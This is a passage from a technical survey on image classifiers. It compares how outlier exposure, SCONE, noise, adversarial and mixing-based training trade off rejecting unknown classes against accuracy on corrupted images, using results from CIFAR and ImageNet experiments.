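| ImageNet-200 | entropy | ImageNet-800 | 84.9% | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | energy | ImageNet-800 | 84.1% | 73.3% | 59.7% |

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure with ImageNet-RC cut the share of unknown images accepted from 42.0% to 6.6%, but it also cut accuracy on noisy images by almost 15 points. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, so the usual tests would not have shown this loss.

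The choice of outliers probably explains part of this loss. ImageNet-RC is a shrunken copy of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include dogs, cats, frogs and trucks. These are known classes in CIFAR-10, so some of the training taught the network to doubt objects it should recognise. *OpenOOD v1.5* avoided this problem in its TIN-597 set by taking 800 ImageNet classes and removing 203 that were related to the CIFAR classes. With TIN-597, the loss on noisy images was about 7 points instead of 15. The two sets also differ in size and other ways, so the overlap may not account for the whole difference.

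The improvement in detection may be somewhat exaggerated as well. One of the six unknown datasets, LSUN-R, contains obvious resizing artefacts, and *OpenOOD v1.5* excludes it because these artefacts make detection trivial. The improvement is still real on CIFAR-10, where outlier exposure raised the AUROC in the *OpenOOD v1.5* tests from 88.0% to 94.8% for near unknown classes and from 90.7% to 96.0% for far ones.

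Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight λ, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-RC:

| Entropy weight | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 | Energy weight | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 35.2% | 0 | 90.5% | 20.6% |
| 0.0005 | 86.4% | 8.4% | 0.0001 | 90.5% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 84.5% | 6.4% | 0.001 | 89.7% | 13.5% |
| 0.05 | 82.0% | 5.7% | 0.01 | 83.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.5% | 5.6% | 0.1 | 75.6% | 6.1% |

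A weight of 0.5 gave an accuracy of 72.6% in the main results but 81.5% here, so these numbers are useful mainly for the trend. More weight on the outliers generally improved detection and lowered accuracy, but the amount of accuracy lost for a given improvement in detection varied a great deal. With the entropy loss, the smallest weight produced 91% of the total improvement in FPR95 but only 45% of the total loss of accuracy. With the energy loss, a weight of 0.001 cut FPR95 by 7 points and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. Engineers who increase the weight until detection stops improving may therefore lose a lot of accuracy for very little improvement in detection.

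Li and colleagues found a similar loss with a smaller network. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using TIN-597 as the outliers, and averaged the results of three training runs. Outlier exposure improved detection for most of the six unknown datasets but not for MNIST digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy on known classes under covariate shift by more than ten points. They argue that training a network to be uncertain about a large and varied set of images also makes it uncertain about images it should recognise.

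The shifted test sets were CIFAR-10-C and two collections of ordinary photographs, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Both collections, like TIN-597, include photographs from ImageNet. The network might therefore have learned to be less confident on images that look like shrunken ImageNet photographs, which would hurt it especially on those two sets. That cannot explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, which consists of corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

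### Which corruptions suffer

Zhang and colleagues also tested outlier exposure on all 15 types of corruption in CIFAR-10-C. The table gives the share of images the network mislabelled for some of these types, and the average over all 15.

| Corruption | Standard training | Outliers from ImageNet-RC | Outliers from TIN-597 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 53.4% | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| Impulse noise | 44.1% | 70.9% | 56.5% |
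| Glass blur | 42.4% | 82.0% | 52.0% |
| Frost | 18.0% | 31.8% | 24.6% |
| Fog | 9.6% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| Contrast | 18.2% | 17.0% | 16.4% |
| JPEG compression | 18.6% | 21.4% | 41.3% |
| Average of all 15 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 30.0% |

With ImageNet-RC, glass blur and the three types of noise accounted for 72% of the added errors. Accuracy changed little on images with fog and improved slightly on images with altered contrast. A test with Gaussian noise alone, like the one in the main results, therefore uses a corruption for which the harm is unusually large.

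The results for JPEG compression are odd. Errors more than doubled when the training outliers came from TIN-597 but rose by only 3 points when they came from ImageNet-RC. The same jump appeared on CIFAR-100. The TIN-597 pictures may contain compression artefacts that the CIFAR pictures lack, in which case the network could have learned to treat artefacts as a sign of an outlier. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the JPEG result or test this explanation.

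*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that detectors trained with outliers tend to overfit the covariate shift between datasets. A network that separates outliers from known images by style may give low confidence to any known object whose image has taken on the outliers' style.

### Larger images

The harm almost vanished on ImageNet-200. Accuracy on noisy images was 74.8% with or without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure slightly lowered the average error over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, from 57.9% to 57.1%, while training with the energy loss raised it to 58.5%.

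Detection improved little, however. Outlier exposure reduced FPR95 from 58.2% to 53.6%, but using the energy score with the standard network gave a lower 51.9%. In the *OpenOOD v1.5* tests on ImageNet-200, outlier exposure raised the AUROC by 1.5 points for near unknown classes and lowered it by 1.1 points for far ones.

These results have at least two possible explanations. The first is the choice of outliers, which came from the other 800 ImageNet classes and so had the same style as the known images. A network can't separate the two by compression or sharpness and must look at the objects, which should make it less likely to doubt a corrupted image. The second, less encouraging explanation is that the training had little effect of any kind. The experiment can't distinguish between them. A large gain in detection on ImageNet with no loss on corrupted images would be stronger evidence against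 a trade-off.

In 2023, *OpenOOD v1.5* reported that no method that trains with outliers had shown success on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet. More recent studies have trained with outliers on larger images of street scenes, but they measured the harm to known classes only on uncorrupted images. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined networks that label every pixel of a scene. Training with outliers substantially improved detection of unknown classes, but it lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions of known classes by about 2%.

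*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) used an image generator to paint unfamiliar objects into street scenes. Performance on known objects and performance on unknown ones peaked at different numbers of painted objects. A quarter of the full set brought most of the benefit for unknown objects, with no measurable loss in performance on known ones. Similarly, in the sweep of weights on CIFAR-10, a little outlier training achieved much of the gain. It is unclear whether the known objects would have remained as easy to recognise in snow.

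### When the outliers include corrupted images

The largest losses come from Bai and colleagues, who trained a smaller Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. They wanted to use unlabelled pictures that a system collects during use, and such pictures will include known objects in bad conditions. Their simulated collection consisted of 50% known images with Gaussian noise, 40% clean known images and 10% unknown objects. They compared their own method, SCONE, with three earlier ones that treat the collection as a source of outliers. These are the results with house numbers as the unknown class:

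| Training | Accuracy, noisy | Accuracy, clean | FPR95 with energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.1% | 94.8% | 35.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 37.6% | 94.7% | 0.8% |
| Energy loss | 20.7% | 90.2% | 0.9% |
| WOODS | 52.8% | 94.9% | 2.1% |

Nine out of ten "outliers" in this experiment showed known classes, and half of them had the same kind of noise as the test images, so the fall from 75.1% to 37.6% is not a fair measure of what outlier exposure does in general. The training directly taught the network to doubt both noisy and clean pictures of known objects. Labelled training images corrected the damage for clean pictures, where accuracy stayed at 94.7%, but there were no labelled noisy images to do the same for noisy pictures.

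WOODS, a 2022 method by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, is designed for a collection that includes some clean known images. It trains the model to flag as many of the collected images as possible while flagging no more than 5% of the labelled clean images and still classifying them well. Bai and colleagues explain that this puts the rejection boundary as close as possible to the clean images. Noisy images then fall on the wrong side of it, and their probabilities move towards uniform.

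For WOODS, they also varied the share of noisy images in the collection while keeping unknown objects at 10%:

| Noisy known images in the collection | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.4% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 65.6% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 52.8% | 1.8% |

When the collection contained no noisy images, WOODS was slightly more accurate than the standard network on noisy test images and still accepted only 1.2% of house numbers. Almost all of the harm in this experiment therefore came from noisy images contaminating the collection. Bai and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison for outlier exposure or the energy loss.

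Uncontaminated outliers can still do harm. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, WOODS lost 7 points on noisy CIFAR-10 images when its outliers came from ImageNet-RC, which contained no artificially corrupted images. House numbers are a narrow class that looks very different from a noisy picture of a frog or a truck, and the collection contained the same kind of unknown object as the test. ImageNet-RC is far more varied and overlaps with the known classes. This difference fits the theorem's prediction that the conflict weakens when corrupted and unknown images are easier to tell apart.

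Contamination is a practical problem because engineers rarely check outliers one by one. Even the street-scene study with painted objects found that its generated outliers contained altered versions of known objects unless the researchers restored the regions where those objects appeared. The problem would be larger for a car that collects its own outliers during the winter, since many of its unlabelled pictures would show other cars in the snow.

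### From lower accuracy to wrong rejections

These studies report accuracy without rejection alongside FPR95, so the number of wrong rejections is unknown.

After outlier exposure with ImageNet-RC, the CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues labelled 72.6% of noisy images correctly, so a system that used it could return correct labels for at most that share. The standard network labelled 87.4% correctly. A system that used the standard network would have to reject 17% of those correctly labelled images to return as few correct labels as the first system would if it rejected nothing.

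Wrong rejections probably increased too. Average entropy rose from 0.11 to 1.05 after energy training, which is a large loss of confidence. If the nine other classes shared the remaining probability equally, MSP would have fallen from about 98.5% to 77%. The threshold depends on clean images, and accuracy on those stayed the same. Unless the scores of clean images fell by a similar amount, more of the correctly labelled noisy images must have dropped below the threshold.

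Some of the lost accuracy may be less dangerous than it looks. If outlier training makes a network both wrong and unsure about a noisy image, the system may reject the image instead of returning the wrong label. A car with such a network would hand control to the driver more often in snow, but would not necessarily act on more wrong labels.

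## Do corruption-tolerant models become overconfident about unknown objects?

Outlier training lowers a classifier's confidence, which can hurt its performance on corrupted images. Training for corruption tolerance instead teaches the network to answer "car" for every altered picture of a car. Spratling conjectured that such a network would also label more unknown objects with high confidence. Experiments support this conjecture for some kinds of training, mainly noise on small images and adversarial training. Other kinds improved both tolerance and the rejection of unknown classes, or improved tolerance with little loss in rejection.

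### How tolerance could produce false confidence

Tolerance training usually applies a random alteration c to each training image x and keeps the label y. The network then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[-\log p(y \mid c(x))\big].$$

This loss approaches zero only if the model gives the correct class a probability close to 1 on every altered version of an image. Training therefore raises confidence on a wider range of images than the clean training set covers, and some images of unknown objects may fall within that range.

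A network can lower the loss in two different ways, as the invented example of the car, the snowy car and the tractor illustrates. It could double all its logits, or it could stop using the surface details that snow hides, so that a snowy car produces the same logits as a clean one. Those details might also distinguish a tractor from a car.

| MSP | Before | Logits doubled | Surface details ignored |
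|---|---|---|---|
| Car, clean | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Car in snow | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Tractor | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Doubling the logits only adds overconfidence. The three images keep their order, so engineers can undo the change by halving the logits or raising the threshold, but the tractor still scores above the snowy car. In the last column, the network won't wrongly reject the snowy car, but it has lost the features that distinguished the tractor. No threshold can separate the two images, and no other score computed from the remaining features can either. Separating them would require different training or information from elsewhere in the network.

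In an intermediate case, the features still differ but the final layer assigns high confidence to both. A score that measures distance in feature space might then detect a tractor that MSP misses.

AUROC helps tell these cases apart because it depends only on the order of the scores. If training raised every confidence score in the same way, AUROC would hardly change.

### Five training methods compared

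Spratling trained ResNet-18 networks in five ways and measured DAR, the share of images handled properly, with MSP and a threshold that accepted 95% of correctly labelled clean images. Apart from standard training, the methods were:

- noise training, which adds random noise to the training images
- adversarial training, which uses small changes designed to make the network fail
- PixMix, which blends training images with intricate pictures such as fractals
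- RegMixup, which adds a second loss on blends of two training images, labelled with both classes in proportion

| Known classes | Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | DAR, corrupted | DAR, novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 94.5% | 74.6% | 80.9% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | noise | 88.7% | 82.3% | 84.9% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 83.9% | 75.7% | 80.3% | 49.8% |
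| CIFAR-10 | PixMix | 94.1% | 88.3% | 85.4% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | RegMixup | 94.7% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | standard | 76.7% | 49.7% | 67.6% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | noise | 65.2% | 57.3% | 70.9% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 57.5% | 47.3% | 62.5% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | PixMix | 73.7% | 62.9% | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | RegMixup | 76.3% | 53.5% | 69.5% | 43.4% |

Noise training on CIFAR-10 is the clearest case of the trade-off. It raised DAR on corrupted images by 4 points, but it also raised the share of unknown images that the system accepted from 25% to 48%. The 4-point gain may overstate how much the method helps with other kinds of corruption, since three of the 15 standard corruptions are types of noise.

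On CIFAR-100, noise training appears to improve both results, but the improvement on novel classes depends on the threshold and the type of unknown image. With the looser 99% threshold, the noise-trained network rejected 17.8% of unknown images and the standard one 18.5%. Noise training also lowered AUROC by 10 points for textures and 6 points for CIFAR-10 images, and raised it only for house numbers, by 2 points. Spratling pools the unknown images before computing DAR, so house numbers may account for much of the gain, since their full test set has 26,032 images, compared with 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

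PixMix is the strongest counterexample to the conjecture. It gave the best result on corrupted images and on novel classes for both datasets, and it remained the best with the looser threshold. But it didn't help with every unknown class. For the CIFAR-100 network, AUROC rose from 77% to 88% on textures and from 79% to 88% on house numbers, but fell from 76% to 74% on CIFAR-10 images, which look most like the known ones. PixMix may mainly teach a network that patterns and textures are not objects. That would barely change how well the network does the harder task of telling a new animal from a familiar one.

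PixMix did not eliminate wrong rejections either. On CIFAR-10, its DAR on corrupted images (85.4%) was lower than its accuracy with no rejection (88.3%), so the threshold removed more correct labels than wrong ones. These figures imply that the system wrongly rejected between 3% and 17% of the corrupted images that the network labelled correctly.

Adversarial training did worse than standard training in both DAR columns on both datasets, which means it led models to accept more unknown objects. It also barely improved accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, since it was not designed to make models tolerate corruptions such as snow and blur.

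### Overconfidence or lost features?

If noise training had only distorted the softmax probabilities, another score might have repaired the damage. Spratling repeated the tests with several scores, including energy:

| DAR, novel classes | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, MSP | CIFAR-100, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 81.0% | 42.4% | 56.8% |
| Noise | 51.9% | 52.8% | 46.7% | 50.6% |
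| Adversarial | 49.8% | 44.4% | 39.0% | 40.3% |
| PixMix | 88.0% | 90.1% | 61.0% | 68.3% |
| RegMixup | 69.4% | 59.9% | 43.4% | 23.6% |

The energy score hardly helps the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network. The highest logit and a newer score called GEN reached 56% and 55% on it, compared with over 81% for both on the standard network. AUROC with MSP also fell by 3 to 6 points for all three unknown datasets. Uniform overconfidence can't explain this, because it would have barely changed the order of the images.

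The results are consistent with lost features but don't prove that features were lost. All four scores use the logits, so the features may still contain differences that the final layer doesn't use. The noise-trained network may also have become less confident about known objects rather than more confident about unknown ones. Its accuracy on clean images fell by almost 6 points, and if its confidence on correctly classified images fell too, the threshold had to drop to keep accepting 95% of them. A lower threshold accepts more unknown objects even if their scores haven't changed. DAR can't distinguish between these explanations.

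Adversarial training gives better evidence of real overconfidence. Spratling also tested images that show nothing recognisable, such as photographs with their pixels shuffled, which have no wheels or fur that a network could mistake for those of a known object. The standard CIFAR-10 network rejected 63% of these images and the adversarially trained one only 13%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC for images of random noise fell from 94% to 16%, so after adversarial training a noise image usually received a higher MSP than a photograph of a known class.

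He also cites a 2020 result by Tramèr and colleagues that greater adversarial robustness can make a classifier less sensitive to changes in the object itself, which suggests that the classifier loses features. Adversarial training may therefore cause both problems.

### Mixup and the energy score

The most extreme result comes from Mixup, which trains a network only on blends of two images. Bai and colleagues compared it with their own method, using CIFAR-10 as the known classes. Mixup raised accuracy on noisy images from 75.1% to 79.2%. But with the energy score, the share of images of house numbers accepted as known at the usual threshold rose from 35.6% to 97.3%, slightly more than the roughly 95% that a random score would have accepted.

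The energy score probably accounts for much of this result, which looks like a great deal to give up for 4 points of accuracy. Unlike MSP, the energy score changes when every logit shifts by the same amount, and the training loss doesn't penalize such shifts. Ordinary training separates the logits of known images so widely that small shifts rarely matter. Blended images have blended labels, which train the network to keep its logits closer together, so the same shifts can matter more.

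Suppose a standard network with ten classes gives a known image an MSP of 0.999, with the other nine classes equally likely and logits that average zero. The image's energy score is 8.2. An unknown image whose logits are all 2 has an MSP of 0.1 and an energy score of 4.3, so both scores rank the known image higher. If Mixup lowers the known image's MSP to 0.9, its energy score falls to 4.1. The energy score now ranks the unknown image higher, although MSP still separates the two images at 0.9 and 0.1.

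Spratling's results for RegMixup fit this account. On CIFAR-10, rejection of novel classes fell by 5 points with MSP and by 21 with energy. On CIFAR-100, it rose by 1 point with MSP and fell by 33 with energy. RegMixup lowered the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC by less than 2 points with MSP when the unknown class was house numbers, as in the experiment by Bai and colleagues.

RegMixup is milder than Mixup because it keeps the ordinary loss on unblended images, and the networks also differed, so the size of the remaining harm is uncertain. The obvious check is to test the Mixup network itself with MSP. Without that result, the 97.3% figure is a good reason for engineers not to combine Mixup with the energy score, but it is weak evidence that Mixup makes networks overconfident.

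### The leading robust networks

Spratling also tested highly ranked networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for accuracy on adversarial or corrupted images. The CIFAR-10 results are below, with his own standard ResNet-18 for comparison. For the two adversarial groups, ℓ₂ limits the size of the attacker's change over the whole image, and ℓ∞ limits the change to each pixel.

| Network | Trained to tolerate | DAR, corrupted | DAR, novel classes |
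|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | nothing in particular | 80.9% | 74.6% |
| WideResNet18-2 | corruption | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| ResNet-18 | corruption | 89.7% | 56.4% |
| WideResNet70-16 (Wang) | attacks, ℓ₂ | 88.7% | 73.5% |
| WideResNet70-16 (Rebuffi) | attacks, ℓ₂ | 88.2% | 75.8% |
| WideResNet94-16 | attacks, ℓ∞ | 86.7% | 59.3% |
| MeanSparse RaWRN70-16 | attacks, ℓ∞ | 86.7% | 60.1% |

He calls the corruption-trained networks surprisingly good at rejecting unknown classes. They did better than some of the adversarially trained ones, but on CIFAR-10 neither matched his own standard network. The one that did best on corrupted images accepted 44% of unknown images, compared with 25% for a standard network of the same design.

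The ℓ₂ networks nearly avoided the trade-off, improving greatly on corrupted images while performing almost the same on novel classes. However, they have 267 million parameters, about 24 times as many as a ResNet-18, so the type of training may not fully explain these results.

Results were better on CIFAR-100, where two of the three corruption-trained networks beat the standard one on both measures. One of them, a ResNet-18, scored 78.0% on corrupted images and 52.1% on novel classes, compared with 67.6% and 42.4% for the standard network. The third improved on corrupted images but lost about 3 points on novel classes. The best robust ImageNet network still accepted 53% of novel images, but there was no standard network to compare it with, so it is unclear whether robust training was the cause.

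### Does higher accuracy protect against the problem?

Influential work suggests that better classifiers are also better at rejecting unknown classes. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained small networks with three methods on standard datasets, keeping some classes back as unknown. Accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for the unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95. They then tested many network designs trained on ImageNet. The correlation was 0.88 for 1,000 unknown classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for 1,000 that did not. Within the ResNet family, the correlations were almost perfect.

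They also improved detection by improving the classifier with longer training, stronger augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and other standard techniques. The resulting ordinary classifier matched or beat specialised methods on several benchmarks. Augmentation is a form of tolerance training, so this result is evidence against a general trade-off.

Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain the link between a classifier's accuracy and its ability to detect unknown classes. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. With unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest for a perfectly calibrated classifier. They therefore expect more accurate networks to be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a more reliable sign of an unknown class.

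Calibration makes a classifier's confidence match its accuracy on known classes, but it doesn't guarantee low confidence on unknown objects, because its definition averages only over images of known classes. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on cars, buses and bicycles and still label every tractor "car" with 99% confidence.

The accuracy in these correlations is also measured on clean images. Another possible explanation for Spratling's results is therefore that noise and adversarial training harmed rejection by making the networks worse classifiers, regardless of their effect on tolerance. His other networks fit this explanation less well. RegMixup slightly raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 while rejection got worse, and PixMix lowered clean accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-100 while rejection improved by 19 points.

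Krumpl and colleagues tested the link under tighter control, running 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet by different methods, with eight datasets of unknown classes. Among networks less accurate than the original ResNet-50, which labels 76.2% of clean images correctly, detection improved with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38). Among the more accurate networks, the correlation was −0.08, a very slight decline, so extra accuracy had stopped helping.

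Most of the less accurate networks came from adversarial training. Accuracy and detection both fell as the ℓ₂ limit on changes to the training images rose. Accuracy was 75.9% at a limit of 0, 70.5% at 1 and 56.2% at 5, while the mean AUROC was 88.9%, 86.0% and about 74%. Because the decline is gradual, adversarial training itself probably causes it, though these results don't separate the effect of tolerance from that of lower accuracy.

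Misclassified images explain part of the link between accuracy and detection. Averaged over the 56 networks, MSP separated correctly classified known images from unknown ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, compared with only 67.7% for misclassified known images. A less accurate network misclassifies more images, which lowers its overall AUROC. But Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and slight fall when they excluded misclassified images, so misclassification is not the whole explanation.

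### Alterations that resemble a new object

The mechanism should be most dangerous when an altered picture of a known class looks like an unknown class. For example, if 6 is a known digit and 9 an unknown one, a network that learns to label rotated sixes as "6" may also label nines as "6".

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2022), in *OOD Augmentation May Be at Odds with Open-Set Recognition*, measured how far different alterations move images from the training data. They trained a network without augmentation, then used MSP to separate altered images from the originals. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC was 60% for cutting out small squares, 75% for noise, 90% for rotation and 97% for adversarial changes.

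They then trained small vision transformers on six classes of each dataset and treated the other four as unknown. On house numbers, AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mixture of alterations, gave an AUROC of 94.4%. Adding flips and rotations lowered it to 86.6%. On CIFAR-10, the same addition lowered the AUROC by only 2.5 points, perhaps because a flipped frog still looks like a frog rather than another animal.

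Avoiding strong alterations isn't enough, though. Cutting out squares changed CIFAR-10 images least but gave an AUROC of only 76.8%, compared with 82.0% for AutoAugment. Azizmalayeri and Rohban conclude that training images need enough variety to prevent overfitting but shouldn't differ too much from real images. They did not test the networks on corrupted images, so the best augmentation for rejecting unknown classes may not be the best for recognizing known classes in snowy or blurred images.

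Supervised contrastive learning builds tolerance into the features by pulling together those of all images of a class, including altered versions, and pushing them away from those of other classes. The features of an unknown object that slightly resembles a known class may then end up close to that class's features. Azizmalayeri and Rohban saw this in plots of the features, and standard training did better than contrastive training in five of their six comparisons.

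However, tighter classes don't always hurt detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a study by Harun and colleagues in which more tightly clustered features helped a network detect unfamiliar images but reduced its ability to generalise. Tightening probably helps if unknown objects stay between clusters, where they are easy to spot, but not if training pulls them into a cluster, where they are very hard to spot.

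### Which kinds of training carry the risk?

Krumpl and colleagues' collection includes many methods engineers use to improve tolerance or accuracy. The AUROC below is an average over detectors and unknown datasets. Calibration error measures the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy on known images.

| Training on ImageNet | Accuracy, clean | Calibration error | Mean AUROC, unknown classes |
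|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 75.9% | 3.5% | 88.9% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 1.9% | 89.7% |
| PRIME | 77.0% | 2.8% | 88.6% |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.4% | 1.5% | 88.1% |
| RegMixup | 76.7% | 2.9% | 88.1% |
| NoisyMix | 77.1% | 12.9% | 86.4% |
| Diffusion-like noise | 67.3% | 1.8% | 84.2% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 20.4% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8% | 79.7% |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.4% | 6.5% | 79.0% |

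AugMix fits the conjecture least well. It penalises a network for giving different probabilities to differently altered versions of the same image, which is almost exactly the training that should cause overconfidence. Yet its mean AUROC is slightly higher than that of the network trained without perturbation. PRIME, which applies random filters and changes of colour and shape, lowered mean AUROC by 0.3 points. With one network per method, differences this small mean little, but they rule out a loss close to the 23 points of DAR lost through noise training on CIFAR-10. PixMix brought no gain here, so its success on small images may not carry over to large ones.

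Training with noise again hurt the detection of unknown classes when it also greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. Diffusion-like noise, the kind that image generators learn to remove, lowered clean accuracy by almost 9 points and AUROC by almost 5.

The large calibration errors of Mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, probably reflect too little confidence on known images rather than too much, since blended labels discourage certainty. Krumpl and colleagues found that these methods narrow the range of the highest logits, so known and unknown images overlap more. The harm therefore depends heavily on the score used to detect unknown images. ReAct and SCALE, which rely on the size of particular features, performed much worse on the more accurate networks. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, averaged only 1.7 points below its result on the original ResNet-50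 across all the training methods. This small loss suggests that the networks had not entirely discarded the features that distinguish known from unknown images.

The risk of overconfidence is greatest for adversarial training that permits large changes to the image, for noise heavy enough to reduce accuracy on clean images, and for alterations that can make a known object resemble an unknown one. Mixup and CutMix are risky mainly when the score used to reject unknowns depends on the size of the logits or features. AugMix and PRIME look safe on ImageNet, and PixMix looks safe on both small and large images, except perhaps for unknown classes that closely resemble known ones.

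## Can training achieve both aims?

Training on outliers usually makes a classifier better at rejecting unknown classes and worse at labelling corrupted images. PixMix improved both on small images, although it only alters the training images and gives the network no examples to reject. SCONE and DUL build both goals into the training objective. SCONE was much more accurate on noisy images than a standard network and usually accepted fewer unknown objects. DUL rejected far more unknown objects without losing accuracy on noisy images. Neither method's experiments directly measured how many corrupted images the system labelled correctly but rejected.

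### SCONE's margin

Bai and colleagues designed SCONE for the unlabelled images that a system collects in use, which mix clean known images, corrupted known images and unknown objects. The method works with the energy E(x), the negative of the energy score, so familiar images should have low energy. Given m collected images x̃ and n labelled clean images x, SCONE looks for network weights θ that solve

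$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{E_\theta(\tilde{x}_i) \le 0\}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{E_\theta(x_j) \ge \eta\} \le \alpha, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_\theta(x_j) \ne y_j\} \le \tau.$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first line minimizes the number of collected images that the network treats as known. The constraints allow at most a share α of the clean images to have energy above the negative margin η, and at most a share τ to get the wrong label. In practice, Bai and colleagues replace these counts with smooth functions that a network can be trained on, and set α to 5%.

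WOODS, the earlier method that handled noisy images so poorly, is the special case η = 0. Its boundary sits right beside the clean images, so noisy cars fall on the far side with the deer.

A margin of −10 forces the clean images far inside the boundary, so the network has to raise the logit of the correct class by a lot. Its outputs change gradually across feature space, so images close to the clean cars, including noisy cars, also get a higher logit for "car". The first line of the problem still pushes noisy cars outwards, but the margin takes priority because it is a hard constraint.

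A proposition makes this precise for two classes. It assumes that training satisfies the constraints perfectly, and that every corrupted image lies within a distance δ of a clean image of its class in a fixed feature space. It also assumes that the difference between the two logits changes by at most L per unit of distance. Every corrupted image then gets the right label if

$$\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta.$$

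Suppose Lδ = 6. The margin η must then be below −3.69. With η = −4, the proof shows that the correct logit leads by more than 6.61 on every clean image. Corruption can reduce that lead by at most 6, so the correct logit still leads by more than 0.61.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because L depends on the training. A network can satisfy a stricter margin by scaling up all its logits, but this scales up L too. The proposition also states that the system accepts every corrupted image, but this is trivial because the two logits in the proof's simplified network are always negatives of each other. The energy therefore never rises above −0.69, and the system accepts every image, including those of unknown classes. The case for SCONE therefore depends on its experiments.

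### What the margin gains and costs

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10 and a collection of 50% noisy images of known classes, 40% clean ones and 10% house numbers, which serve as the unknown class. The last column gives the share of held-out images from this collection that the detector flagged as unknown.

| Margin η | Accuracy, noisy | Accuracy, clean | FPR95 | Collection flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
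| 0 (none) | 52.8% | 94.9% | 2.1% | 58.5% |
| −1 | 55.6% | 94.9% | 2.6% | 57.5% |
| −2 | 58.5% | 95.0% | 3.2% | 55.5% |
| −10 | 84.7% | 94.7% | 10.9% | 17.3% |
| −20 | 84.6% | 94.8% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| −50 | 84.6% | 94.8% | 19.2% | 16.2% |

With a margin of −10, SCONE is 32 points more accurate on noisy images than with no margin, but it accepts five times as many house numbers. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. A margin beyond −10 only makes detection worse. SCONE with a margin of −10 still does better on both measures than a standard network, which had 75.1% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 35.6%.

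The last column can be used to estimate roughly what share of the noisy images the detector rejected. With no margin, it flagged 58.5% of a collection in which only about 10% of images showed unknown objects. If it flagged nearly all the house numbers and 5% of the clean images, it must have flagged about 93% of the noisy ones. With a margin of −10, the same calculation gives about 13% of the noisy images. Even if the network would have labelled all of those correctly, they would make up about 15% of the noisy images it labels correctly. Bai and colleagues use the sudden drop in this column to choose the margin, which is practical because it requires no labels.

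The gain in accuracy depends on noisy images being in the collection. Without any, SCONE labelled 76.5% of noisy test images correctly, hardly more than the standard network. Its accuracy rose to 78.3% when noisy images made up 10% of the collection, and to 86.2% at 90%. The proposition doesn't explain this, since its guarantee doesn't use the collected images. One possible cause is the network's normalisation layers, which rescale features by their average and spread in each training batch. These layers could have adapted to the noise just because the batches contained noisy images.

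Results on other unknown classes were less consistent. With the energy score, SCONE accepted fewer images than the standard network on four of five unknown datasets, but the difference was small for photographs of places (37.6% against 40.1%). It accepted slightly more of the cropped scenes from LSUN (10.2% against 8.3%). The standard network with the Mahalanobis score accepted 15% of texture images, while SCONE accepted 37%.

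Bai and colleagues also repeated the comparison with WOODS for 19 types of corruption, each time putting the same corruption in the collection and in the test. Four of them show how much the exchange varies:

| Corruption | Accuracy, WOODS | Accuracy, SCONE | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 38.2% | 69.3% | 1.6% | 12.8% |
| Snow | 88.1% | 90.9% | 2.4% | 13.2% |
| Defocus blur | 94.8% | 94.9% | 0.9% | 11.2% |
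| Fog | 94.7% | 94.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

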